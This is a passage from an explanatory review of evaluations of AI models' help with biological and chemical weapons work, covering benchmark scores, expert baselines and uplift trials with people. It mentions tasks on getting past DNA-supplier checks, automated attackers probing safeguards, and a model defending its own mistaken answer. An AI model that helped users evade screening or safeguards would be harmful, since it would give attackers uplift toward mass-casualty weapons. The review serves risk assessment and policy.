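For the baseline, Liu and colleagues hired biologists who had a PhD or equivalent industry experience and had used Python for at least two years. The biologists had up to five hours per task, couldn't use AI, and earned $200 for each task they finished. The baseline for each task used scores from nine to 13 people.

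| Task | Experts' average | Models' averages, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 33% | 70% to 100% |
| Getting past supplier checks | 22% | 39% to 78% |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 51% to 100% |

The models' averages leave out refusals. Only four of the eight models answered enough of the supplier-check task to get a usable score, and the perfect score on DNA design came from a model that refused in at least half of its attempts.

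Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on every task, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the median expert more or less failed two of the tasks. The averages and percentiles in their paper only fit together if about seven of the 12 experts on the DNA design task, and about seven of the 13 on the supplier-check task, scored close to zero. The other experts did much better, and three of the eight models outscored only seven of the 12 experts on DNA design.

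Liu and colleagues suspect that the format held the experts back. Biologists normally design DNA with a dedicated tool or by hand, but here they had to write code. Some submissions contained programming errors, and the experts got no feedback on one task before starting the next. The baseline therefore partly measures the experts' programming skill. The result is still relevant to the risk from attackers who can't program, but it doesn't show that the models know more biology than the experts.

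Unlike most biology tests, the robot task included a check against the physical world. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real robot, using a standard commercial kit. A human assistant described the set-up, supplied photographs and passed on error messages. All three attempts produced the expected DNA. The success rate was lower in the simulator, probably because the model didn't always check its work there, whereas the assistant kept sending errors back until the program ran. An automatic test can therefore understate what a model will do for a user who keeps reporting errors.

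ABLE, another SecureBio benchmark, tests whether a language model can operate specialist AI tools for biology, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold 3. Its nine tasks follow a protein design project that could have harmful uses, from planning the work to checking the finished designs. Some answers are marked right or wrong against a reference, while another AI model marks the plan against a list of necessary steps. SecureBio has expert baselines for only three of the nine tasks. GPT-5.5 also refused so often that its scores on its other attempts support few conclusions.

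Both tests cover only work that a model can do on a computer. Liu and colleagues call this the most important limit on what ABC-Bench covers, and want future tasks to include more than coding.

### What experts learn by talking to a model

A specialist interviewing a model can follow up on a strange answer, which a fixed test can't do. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience questioned GPT-5.5 for SecureBio to find out how willing it was to answer high-risk questions and how far its knowledge went. When they gave it a research aim and a set of samples, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real study with unpublished results. This is good evidence of planning ability, since the model can't have read the study.

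They also saw the model misread a paper and defend the mistake when questioned, until someone pointed out the error. A multiple-choice test would have recorded the wrong answer but not the model's defense of it. An expert would probably catch such a mistake, but a beginner might lose weeks to it.

These conversations are hard to compare across models. The experts ask different questions each time, get better at asking, and know which model they are talking to. SecureBio found it difficult to compare GPT-5.5 directly with the older GPT-5.4 because the two models had different safeguards. GPT-5.5 also refused many questions in two of the experts' own fields, which limited how well those experts could judge its knowledge there.

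Ackerman and colleagues make expert judgements easier to compare by sending every model the same prompts and having specialists rate each response on fixed scales for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept it. However, the specialists cannot ask follow-up questions, which are the main benefit of a conversation.

### When the models beat the experts

In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent on VCT, 56.2 on molecular biology, 64.7 on human pathogens and 53.2 on World Class Biology. SecureBio reports that the model beat every expert on all four sets, apart from one person who had answered only two of the World Class Biology questions. Earlier OpenAI models had beaten the experts on the three newer sets, but only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so on VCT.

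People often call a test saturated at this point, but the word has two meanings. It can mean that models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them, or only that they have passed the human baseline. Anthropic described VCT as saturated in 2025 because its model had beaten the experts' average. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8 per cent. The best score had risen to 52.0 per cent ten months later, so VCT still had plenty of room to rank models, and probably still does.

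Ranking models by score is useful even when every leading model beats every expert. It can show that a new model is no better than one a developer has already judged, or how far open models are behind closed ones. A developer can also repeat a test after unlearning to see whether the score falls. But nobody can now use these tests to argue that a leading model is safe because it knows less than a virologist. It is also not known whether going from 52 to 60 per cent on VCT would make any difference to an attacker.

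The virologists averaged only 22.1 per cent on the test, even though they can run experiments. When an experiment fails, they try again, ask a colleague or look more closely at the dish, and the test allows none of that. The score therefore doesn't measure the ability to run experiments, and a model's score of 52 per cent doesn't mean that it is twice as good at laboratory work as they are.

Ho and Berg tried to work out which of the tests were informative. This matters because automatically marked question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. They judged VCT substantially more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it is difficult and targets unwritten knowledge relevant to creating an animal pathogen. In their view, the claim that a model could help an amateur is especially credible if the model beats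 experts on VCT, though they remain sceptical of inferring real help from any question set.

The ranking seems right, because the other two tests mostly ask for knowledge that an attacker could look up, while VCT at least tries to ask for something scarcer. Four of VCT's authors gave feedback on the article, but readers can check Ho and Berg's reasons for themselves. The argument is weaker where it moves from scarce knowledge to real help, since VCT tests neither physical skill nor access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg answer that expert virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles, and that plenty of people already have laboratory access. These replies are reasonable, but they are claims about attackers, which can't be checked with VCT scores.

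### Checking the scores against real work

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review the evidence and conclude that models mainly help with digital tasks, while tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. They also warn that benchmark results don't show that a model can help with a whole experiment. If they are right, test scores could keep rising for some time without the danger changing much.

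The most direct way to check whether VCT scores predict practical help would be to have people do the same harmless laboratory work using models with different scores. If people with higher-scoring models got further, the scores would reflect how much a model helps in the laboratory. If scores rose over several generations of models but people's success stayed flat, developers should stop treating high scores as a warning that a model could help beginners. A single trial usually can't show this because it tests models from only one generation. The trials would also need to include people with some training, since a model might help a biology graduate much more than a beginner.

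The harmless questions that stand in for sensitive ones need to be checked. A government laboratory allowed to handle sensitive questions could ask models about the same skill twice, once with a harmless organism and once with a controlled one, and compare the scores. A large difference would show that Ackerman and colleagues were right and that many harmless questions have been measuring the wrong knowledge. A small difference, across many models and more than one question format, would support the published tests more strongly than WMDP's 122 withheld questions have.

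## Biology trials with people

A model that outscores virologists on written questions may not make other people better at virology. Researchers test whether it does with uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

### How an uplift trial works

Suppose students who have never worked in a laboratory get eight weeks to learn to grow cells. Some will succeed with only search engines and videos, so the organisers need a control group without an AI model to find out how many. They also have to assign people to the groups at random, because otherwise the keenest students might all choose to use the model. With random assignment and enough people, the groups start out about equally able, so a large difference at the end is probably due to the model.

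Participants have to work on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. Some organisers set laboratory tasks that use the same skills as making a dangerous virus, while others ask for a written attack plan that nobody will carry out.

The organisers should choose one main outcome and register it publicly before seeing any results. A trial with twenty outcomes will often show one impressive difference by luck, and researchers who choose afterwards may pick that one in good faith. The graders shouldn't know which group a sample or plan came from. Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations may affect how they do.

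The number of people a trial needs depends on how rare success is. If one person in twenty succeeds without a model, a model that doubles the rate adds only one success per twenty users, which can't be distinguished from luck in a small trial. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who report a small trial to make clear what it could and couldn't have detected.

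The name "uplift" implies that the model helps, but some of these studies find no improvement, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call it a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. Researchers also define the word in different ways, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Some RAND researchers count any gain in performance, while Britain's AI Security Institute is interested in help for people who want to do harm.

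### Planning an attack on paper

RAND and OpenAI both published planning trials in January 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises RAND's trial, in which 15 teams used either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans were about equally workable. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. The model raised the accuracy of their answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials used models from 2023, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

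Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, published a far larger planning trial in July 2026. They recruited 527 people with little relevant training, 139 of whom worked on biology. Some planned an attack with only a search engine, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some planned without the model and then revised their plan with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

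The paper reports no "material uplift" in biology, but its threshold was high. The model had to improve a score significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. A model that helped only with first drafts would not have met it. The paper doesn't name the model, so outsiders can't compare the result with its scores on other tests. The graders also had to guess whether the plans would work.

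### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had people do physical laboratory work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience in the main techniques. They attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

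The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to pipette accurately, keep cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no protocols. Participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks. To keep the grading blind, two couriers collected samples under code names and shuffled the samples from different groups.

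Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Nine successes in total are too few for a precise comparison. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting people's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

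The organisers had expected many more successes. They assumed that 18.8 per cent of people would succeed without a model and 40.4 per cent with one, and recruited enough people for a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12 per cent without a model and 27 per cent with one. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

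The results for separate tasks are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. However, excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

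Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks to estimate the effect on a typical task of this kind. They estimated that a novice with a model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5 per cent. This estimate deserves less weight than a registered outcome, because they chose the method after seeing that successes were rare. It is consistent, though, with their comparison of 22 steps from four of the tasks, where more of the model group than the internet group completed the step in 21 cases. I read this as modest help, with very large effects unlikely for these people and models.

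The chat logs and surveys partly explain why the models didn't help more. The models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. The model group ordered its first materials sooner than the internet group, but was about as likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became somewhat less confident in them, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

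The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials secretly or connect the tasks into one continuous project. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design. Independent assignment and blind grading also made the result hard to influence.

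### Long tasks at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. In the trial, Scale AI and SecureBio gave 57 novices tasks from eight test sets, including SecureBio's virology questions and the DNA design tasks in ABC-Bench. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

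The trial had two parts. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience usually did one long task each, and access to models was assigned at random.

Novices with models outscored people with only the internet on seven of the eight test sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, people with only the internet 5.1 per cent and expert virologists 22.2 per cent. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 41.3 per cent, people with only the internet 10.4 per cent and experts 31.0 per cent. Four test sets had expert scores, and novices with models outscored the experts on all of them except molecular biology, where the experts scored 32.5 per cent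 and the novices 25.3 per cent.

The comparison with experts is unfair in one respect, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time. The result shows that a patient novice with a model can find answers that an expert doesn't find quickly, but not that the novice could replace the expert.

The comparison between the two groups of novices is sounder, but most of the written results come from ten people. Some participants had worked on evaluating or prompting models before, so they may have been better at using them than most novices. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that people in the internet group secretly used models outside the study platform, which would have made the measured effect smaller.

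The models alone often did better than novices using them. On molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent, nearly twice the score of novices with models. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many fields, on which novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1. The organisers stopped collecting answers on this exam early because a few participants had found its questions posted online, so the novices' higher score may not show that people added something of their own.

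Models gave no advantage on the remaining test set, a long virology design problem. The organisers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the problem, which reduced the advantage of having a model, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions. I would put little weight on this result in either direction.

### How both results can be right

Part of the gap comes from how the two papers report their results. Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 to 17 per cent, so people gave about 3.4 times as many correct answers. The laboratory figure of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so the fair comparison is 3.4 with 1.4. The difference is still big, although the interval around the laboratory figure is wide.

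The age of the models doesn't explain the difference between the two trials. Both used models from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Refusals probably don't explain much of it either. In the laboratory trial the developers' filters were off, although the models may still have refused some requests. In the computer trial, 89.6 per cent of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. An AI system judged this from what participants wrote, so anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it would have counted as having no difficulty.

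The type of task matters more. In a computer test, a novice can succeed by copying a correct answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the advice, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help.

But models seemed to help with some hands-on work, and they sometimes failed to supply knowledge. They seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group managed it too, which surprised the organisers. DNA assembly went badly partly because the models gave wrong answers to a problem that people could have solved on paper. This bad advice kept some novices from reaching the hard bench work.

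Novices in both trials also got less help from the models than they could have. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of sick-looking cells might have produced better advice. Heavy users were no more likely than light users to succeed at cell culture. Beginners may not know which follow-up question to ask, or recognise a wrong answer. In the computer trial, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring works when the model is usually right, but it would have worked against people assembling DNA with the wrong sequence.

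The laboratory trial's main outcome required success at three difficult tasks. Almost everyone failed, so the trial would probably not have detected a moderate benefit from using a model. The computer trial scored each answer separately, so a model could raise the score by helping with any of them.

Together, the trials suggest that by mid-2025 models gave novices much better access to specialist answers and perhaps a little more success in lab work. Neither trial shows that a novice could make a weapon or rules out that a later model could help novices much more.

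### What the organisers can't hold still

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials, and grouped the difficulties the interviewees described into nine problems. The interviewees were mostly American academics and independent researchers, and only one was from an AI company. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the laboratory trial, so the paper isn't a fully independent check on that trial.

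The model can change during a trial. A developer may update it without telling anyone, and one interviewee saw the same model begin to refuse far more often. In the laboratory trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as each came out. Everyone in the model group got them at the same time, so the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result applies to a changing set of models. Developers could avoid this by promising to keep a version fixed for the length of a trial.

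It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI, which now appears in ordinary search results and is available to people at home. The laboratory organisers blocked AI tools on the laptops they supplied and kept the groups in separate rooms. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use of AI, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Some of Paskov's interviewees suggest an amnesty at the end of a trial, so that people can admit to cheating without losing money. Even a control group that never used AI is becoming an artificial comparison, because a real attacker who doesn't have the newest model will probably have an older one.

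People can also get better at using AI. One interviewee thought that a complete beginner might get little from a model today but succeed with the same model after six months of learning to use it. Safety decisions often depend on what people will be able to do over the next few years, but a trial measures what they can do now. The laboratory participants had four hours of training with models, much less than a determined attacker could get.

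Organisers also have to choose one route to a harmful result, and a model that doesn't help with that route may still help with another. The laboratory trial's tasks were realistic, but they covered only part of one way to make a virus.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot at Los Alamos, argues against designing these studies around statistical tests and recommends detailed descriptions of how people work with the AI instead. Such descriptions can be useful, as when the chat logs from the larger trial revealed the wrong DNA sequences. But descriptions of a few people aren't enough to estimate how much a model changes people's chances of success. A good trial can collect both detailed descriptions and statistical evidence.

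### Newer models and expert users

No published laboratory trial appears to have used models from 2026. The September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues still relies on the mid-2025 trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory. Models have improved on the virology questions since that trial, so the 1.42 estimate may be out of date, but nobody has measured by how much.

The main reason is time. One of the laboratory trial's senior authors, writing for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), says the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether faster tests still predict anything, and argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money. LAB-Bench cost an estimated $2.9 million, so the trial was not unusually expensive.

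Trials have also concentrated on novices, although people with training may be more dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes attackers by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. By these criteria, the laboratory participants were unusual because they had a professional laboratory and eight weeks but no team and almost no knowledge, whereas most people with that kind of laboratory already know how to use it.

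Trained biologists have less to learn from a model, so their gain could be small. But they can also ask better questions, catch errors and start much closer to success, so a small gain might be enough to matter. The experts in OpenAI's 2024 trial gained more than the students, though neither result was statistically significant. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that biologists with PhDs planned significantly better with a model than with the internet alone, but that none of their plans was fully workable. These were planning exercises, and there seems to be no published trial of experts using models in the lab.

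METR expects trials with experts doing new research to be substantially harder. Experts are harder to recruit, and new research has no established protocol to judge success against. The work could also come closer to dangerous research and need stricter supervision. A trial could avoid some of these problems by starting with biology graduates and the same harmless tasks the novices did, which would at least show whether biology training changes how much a model helps.

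### A trial that would test the scores

To find out whether models that score well on tests also help people in the laboratory, organisers could repeat the laboratory tasks with four groups. The first would have only the internet, the second a mid-2025 model, and the third a current model that scores much higher on biology tests. The fourth would have the same current model, but a skilled operator would question it for them and pass on its answers without adding any biological knowledge. The models would have no filters or refusal training and would not change during the trial. All participants would first practise using models for several weeks. The organisers would run the whole trial twice, once with novices and once with people with laboratory training.

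Using an operator helps separate two explanations that the 2025 trial could not distinguish. If people with an operator do much better than people who question the same model themselves, then the model could provide the help but novices failed to obtain it. The danger would then grow as people became better at using models. If the two groups do equally badly, the obstacle is either wrong advice or the physical work. Specialists could find out which by checking the advice against what each person did.

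If trained people did better with the current model than with the old one but beginners did not, high scores would be a reason to worry about trained users but only weak evidence about beginners.

The trial's size depends on how large an effect people would worry about. By a standard calculation, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from a baseline of 6.6 per cent requires about 350 people per group. The novice groups alone would then need over a thousand people, which is probably too many. The organisers could instead register progress through the 22 steps as the main outcome, because many more people get partway. But someone who gets further through a protocol may still never finish it.

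Much larger effects are easier to detect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. With a fivefold uplift, about one novice in three would complete the core tasks, and around 35 people per group would usually be enough to detect the effect. The 2025 trial was large enough to detect an effect of that size, but too small to detect modest help.

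## Chemistry tests

The laboratory trials described so far were all in biology. There is much less evidence about chemical weapons, partly because developers and testers usually treat chemical and biological risks as one subject.

### One category or two

Most developers' safety frameworks list chemical weapons alongside biological, radiological and nuclear ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic sets joint thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, reports that OpenAI gave its Deep Research system a single "medium" rating for both. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter essay, says OpenAI uses biology tests to judge whether a model has reached the company's joint threshold.

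There is some reason to group chemistry with biology, since the two share many laboratory methods and toxins belong to both. A tester with only a few days also has good reason to start with biology, because an infectious agent can spread far beyond its release site, which makes the worst case much worse than in chemistry. That justifies spending more time on biology, but it doesn't justify inferring much about a model's chemistry ability from its biology score.

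Chemical agents don't reproduce, so the harm an attacker can do depends on how much they make and how well they deliver it. Making a tiny sample therefore falls far short of making a weapon, and a method that works for a small batch may fail for a large one. Li and colleagues divide the process into obtaining materials, making the substance, purifying and checking it, transporting it, and releasing it. They expect an attacker would have to do most of the chemistry outside a regulated laboratory and without big chemical suppliers. A model that can explain a reaction helps with only a small part of this process.

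Two models can also differ more in chemistry than in biology. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model called CWM, gives results for four models on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick beat Qwen3-Coder by 3.2 points in biology and by 10.6 in chemistry. The four models ranked in the same order in both subjects, so biology scores alone would have given the right chemistry ranking but greatly understated the gap between those two models.

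### Questions that test knowledge

WMDP has 408 chemistry questions, on topics from general chemistry to procurement and deployment. Two extra experts checked each question for sensitive information, and outside lawyers advised on whether publishing the test complied with American export controls. Li and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology and cyber knowledge from models, but not chemistry knowledge, because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage to a model's general abilities. They also compared published questions with withheld ones only in biology, so the comparison doesn't show whether the chemistry questions are good substitutes for the sensitive ones.

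Testers mark these questions either by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters or by reading the answer it writes. Reflection, the company behind the open model Beam, used the first method and counted the likeliest of A, B, C and D as each model's answer. A model can't refuse under this method. Testers who can't see token probabilities have to let the model write its answer, and it may refuse. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, gpt-oss-120b refused 1.7 per cent of the chemistry questions, too few to matter much, but a model with stricter refusal training could lose many more marks this way.

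Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives an expert baseline of 43.3 per cent on the chemistry questions. The best model the lab tested, in mid-2025, scored 79.4 per cent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares open models, which scored between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent. Beam scored 62.4 per cent, and even the weakest model was about 15 points above the expert baseline. With 408 questions, the margin of error is about four points either way, and the 1.2 points between the top three models amount to about five questions.

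Shanghai AI Lab used the expert baseline as an early-warning line. It could not rule out that most of its models needed stronger safeguards for biological and chemical risks, but said that firmer claims would require detailed threat modelling. This conclusion is sensible, but a warning that nearly every model triggers can't show which models need the most attention.

Chemistry scores on WMDP rose only slightly over a year, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Models may have stopped improving at this kind of chemistry. It seems at least as likely that the questions they still get wrong are obscure or badly written, in which case the test can measure little further improvement.

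ChemBench has more than 2,700 questions on general chemistry, including analytical and organic chemistry. A 2025 paper in *Nature Chemistry* used it to compare models with chemists. TakeoverBench's *Chemical weapons development*, a page that tracks models' dangerous abilities, uses ChemBench to measure this risk. The page gives ChemBench's regularly updated leaderboard as one reason for this choice, but now shows 13 months without an update. The top score is 66 per cent, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model.

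The same leaderboard gives DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model, 1 per cent, while a small Llama model scores 47 per cent. R1's score almost certainly understates its chemistry ability, most likely because the marking program couldn't read its answers. Even with the marking fixed, ChemBench would have the same weakness as LAB-Bench in biology, because it mostly measures how useful a model is as a research assistant.

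### Questions that a model should refuse

SOSBench is a refusal test, so a higher score means that the model declined more of the harmful requests. Its 3,000 prompts are based on regulations in six scientific fields, including chemistry. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that 30 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the harmful chemistry requests, while 25 per cent refused fewer than 40 per cent. Refusal rates had barely improved in a year.

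Models did worse on the biology prompts, where only 15 per cent of them passed the 80 per cent mark. By contrast, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that experts often found it much easier to get around safeguards outside biology. Both findings can be true because SOSBench measures how often a wide mix of models decline requests, while AISI's experts were working hard to defeat the safeguards. A model may decline a chemical request when someone simply asks, but still lack the extra filters that some developers have built for biology.

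*ChemSafetyBench* (2024) tests both knowledge and safety with questions about the properties of controlled chemicals, their uses, and the key reaction steps for making them. It combines over 1,700 chemicals with more than 500 question templates, and *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) puts the total at over 30,000 samples. That number overstates the variety, since many questions must differ in little more than the name of the chemical. The synthesis questions also cover single steps, whereas a real synthesis may fail at any of several. About a quarter of the chemicals in the synthesis questions are harmless, which helps testers notice a model that refuses everything.

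Neither kind of score can replace the other. A model that scores 75 per cent on WMDP and has a 90 per cent refusal rate is dangerous if its refusals are easy to get around, while a model that refuses nothing is probably not dangerous if it provides no more information than a school textbook.

### What developers and institutes report

Reflection tested Beam's biology with knowledge questions, agent tasks, refusal prompts and a small trial with people. For chemical weapons, the only results in its report are the WMDP scores, though it also mentions an outside evaluation and Reflection's own tests of harmful assistance and refusal. The report includes no chemistry agent tasks or chemistry trial with people. Reflection rated the chemical risk as "Limited", largely because Beam knows no more than other open models. The WMDP scores support that comparison, but they don't show how dangerous the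 other models are.

AISI uses separate baselines for chemistry and biology. It wrote over 280 private, open-ended chemistry questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Specialists, most with PhDs, scored 48 per cent on these, compared with 38 per cent on the biology set. On questions about failed experiments, chemists scored lower than biologists, with 38 per cent compared with 44 per cent.

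AISI says that models now beat PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology, but its most striking figures are for biology. The best models scored about 60 per cent higher than the biologists on the open-ended questions, while AISI writes only that performance in chemistry is "quickly catching up". Its claim that models are almost 90 per cent better than experts at troubleshooting is based on a comparison with the biologists' score of 44 per cent. The scores it reports for written protocols are also for biology, as is its trial in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. AISI reports no comparable results for chemistry.

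### A narrow range of tasks

*Mind the Chemical Gap* criticises every chemistry benchmark for testing only whether a model knows, can reason about or refuses dangerous chemistry. It mainly calls for a test of how well models can help defenders, in which a model has to spot signs of a secret weapons programme in trade records, satellite images and other public data. Such a test could be very useful, but it wouldn't measure the risk of misuse, since a model could be excellent at detection and still help an attacker.

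The essay deserves limited weight. It suggests that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban, has made the same complaint. But the "commentary" it cites on the organisation's March 2026 report is dated November 2025, four months earlier.

It also overlooks AISI's troubleshooting questions, which test more than recall of facts, and the agent tests that now include chemistry. *PropensityBench* (2025) includes chemical scenarios about synthesis, storage and avoiding detection, but it measures whether a model is inclined to do harm, not whether it would succeed. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026) covers attacks and defences in long tasks for chemistry and materials agents. There seems to be no published chemistry equivalent of ABC-Bench, in which models and paid experts attempted the same weapons-related tasks.

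*FUSE* (2026) makes a similar complaint about dangerous-capability tests in general, arguing that results from separate benchmarks for knowledge, refusal and harm can't be combined because they use different models and scales. To address this, it measures all three on the same models. It estimates knowledge with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. An automated attacker then spends several turns trying to get the model to help, and another AI system judges how usable the resulting answers are.

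Across 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family, but resistance to the attacker did not rise in all of them. The AI judge ranked answers in roughly the same order as three human experts but scored them about 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale, so its scores are better for ranking models than for measuring danger. The method tests only what a model writes, so it can't show whether anyone could produce a dangerous quantity from the answers.

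### Trials with people

The planning trial by Gupta and colleagues had a separate chemistry arm with the same design as the biology arm. Its 137 participants had taken at least one college chemistry course but had not finished a degree in the subject. We found no other published chemistry trial with a control group.

The model did not produce "material uplift" in either subject, by the study's demanding definition. The graders' other judgements of the plans that people made with the model were quite different:

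| | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | 69% | 19% |
| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 11% | 7% |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% |

The study's estimate for mass casualties exceeded its threshold in chemistry but not in biology. The threshold was based on how often real attempts had succeeded in the past. This is the best evidence so far for testing the two subjects separately, because testing only biology would have missed the chemistry result. The comparison isn't exact, since the two arms used different weapons and different technical graders, and one panel of graders may have been stricter.

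The model often gave expert-level instruction without improving people's plans much, perhaps because the search engine already gave them most of what they needed or because they didn't use the model's advice well. Chemistry came closest to material uplift when people revised existing plans, and even then the help was with the practical side of an attack, not the science. All these figures are based on opinions about plans that nobody carried out.

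No laboratory trial in chemistry appears to have been published. AISI mentions internal studies in which novices using a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, but does not say whether any were in chemistry. Brent and McKelvey's example of the Norwegian bomb-maker is more relevant here than it was to viruses, because he did chemical synthesis. But only a trial could show whether a model would make such a success more likely.

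Such a trial would be hard to run. Organisers can't let participants make a chemical weapon, which a treaty with 193 member countries prohibits. A substitute would probably be more dangerous and more tightly regulated the more closely it resembled the weapon. Mistakes in cell culture mostly kill the cells, but a novice in a chemistry laboratory can start a fire or breathe in something toxic. Novices therefore need close supervision, and a supervisor who steps in to prevent a mistake gives them help that an attacker wouldn't have.

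Quantity is even harder to test. Making more of a substance increases the hazard to everyone in the building, and no organiser could reasonably ask participants to buy restricted materials in secret. Organisers would also need to be careful about publishing the results, because an attacker could use a detailed account of where novices failed to decide which problems to solve first.

### What a stronger chemistry test would need

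A chemistry question set that matched the Virology Capabilities Test would need problems that working chemists have faced and that a web search can't solve, such as why a reaction gave the wrong product. Many should include photographs or instrument readings, because chemists rely on both to work out what went wrong. AISI's private questions may already meet some of these requirements, but outsiders would need to see chemistry scores for named models.

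Agent tasks could cover production. A model would plan how to make a harmless compound with a fixed budget and set of equipment. The testers would then change the conditions, for instance by asking for a much larger batch or removing one of the materials. Process chemists would judge whether the new plan was workable, and a laboratory would try some of the small-batch plans. As in biology, a government laboratory could check whether scores on harmless compounds predict scores on controlled ones.

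A trial could have chemistry students make a harmless compound that none of them had made before, in a standard teaching laboratory. Half would have a model and half would have only the internet. The organisers could measure the amount and purity of what each student made, which would show partial progress that a pass or fail result would hide. If most students made at least something, about 85 in each group would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

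## Cyber tests: puzzles, simulated networks and cheating

A cyber tester can let a model break into a computer the tester owns, but no trial organiser can let people make a chemical weapon. The model then uses the same sort of commands against the same sort of software as a criminal would. Cyber tests therefore rely much less on the harmless substitutes that make biology and chemistry scores hard to interpret.

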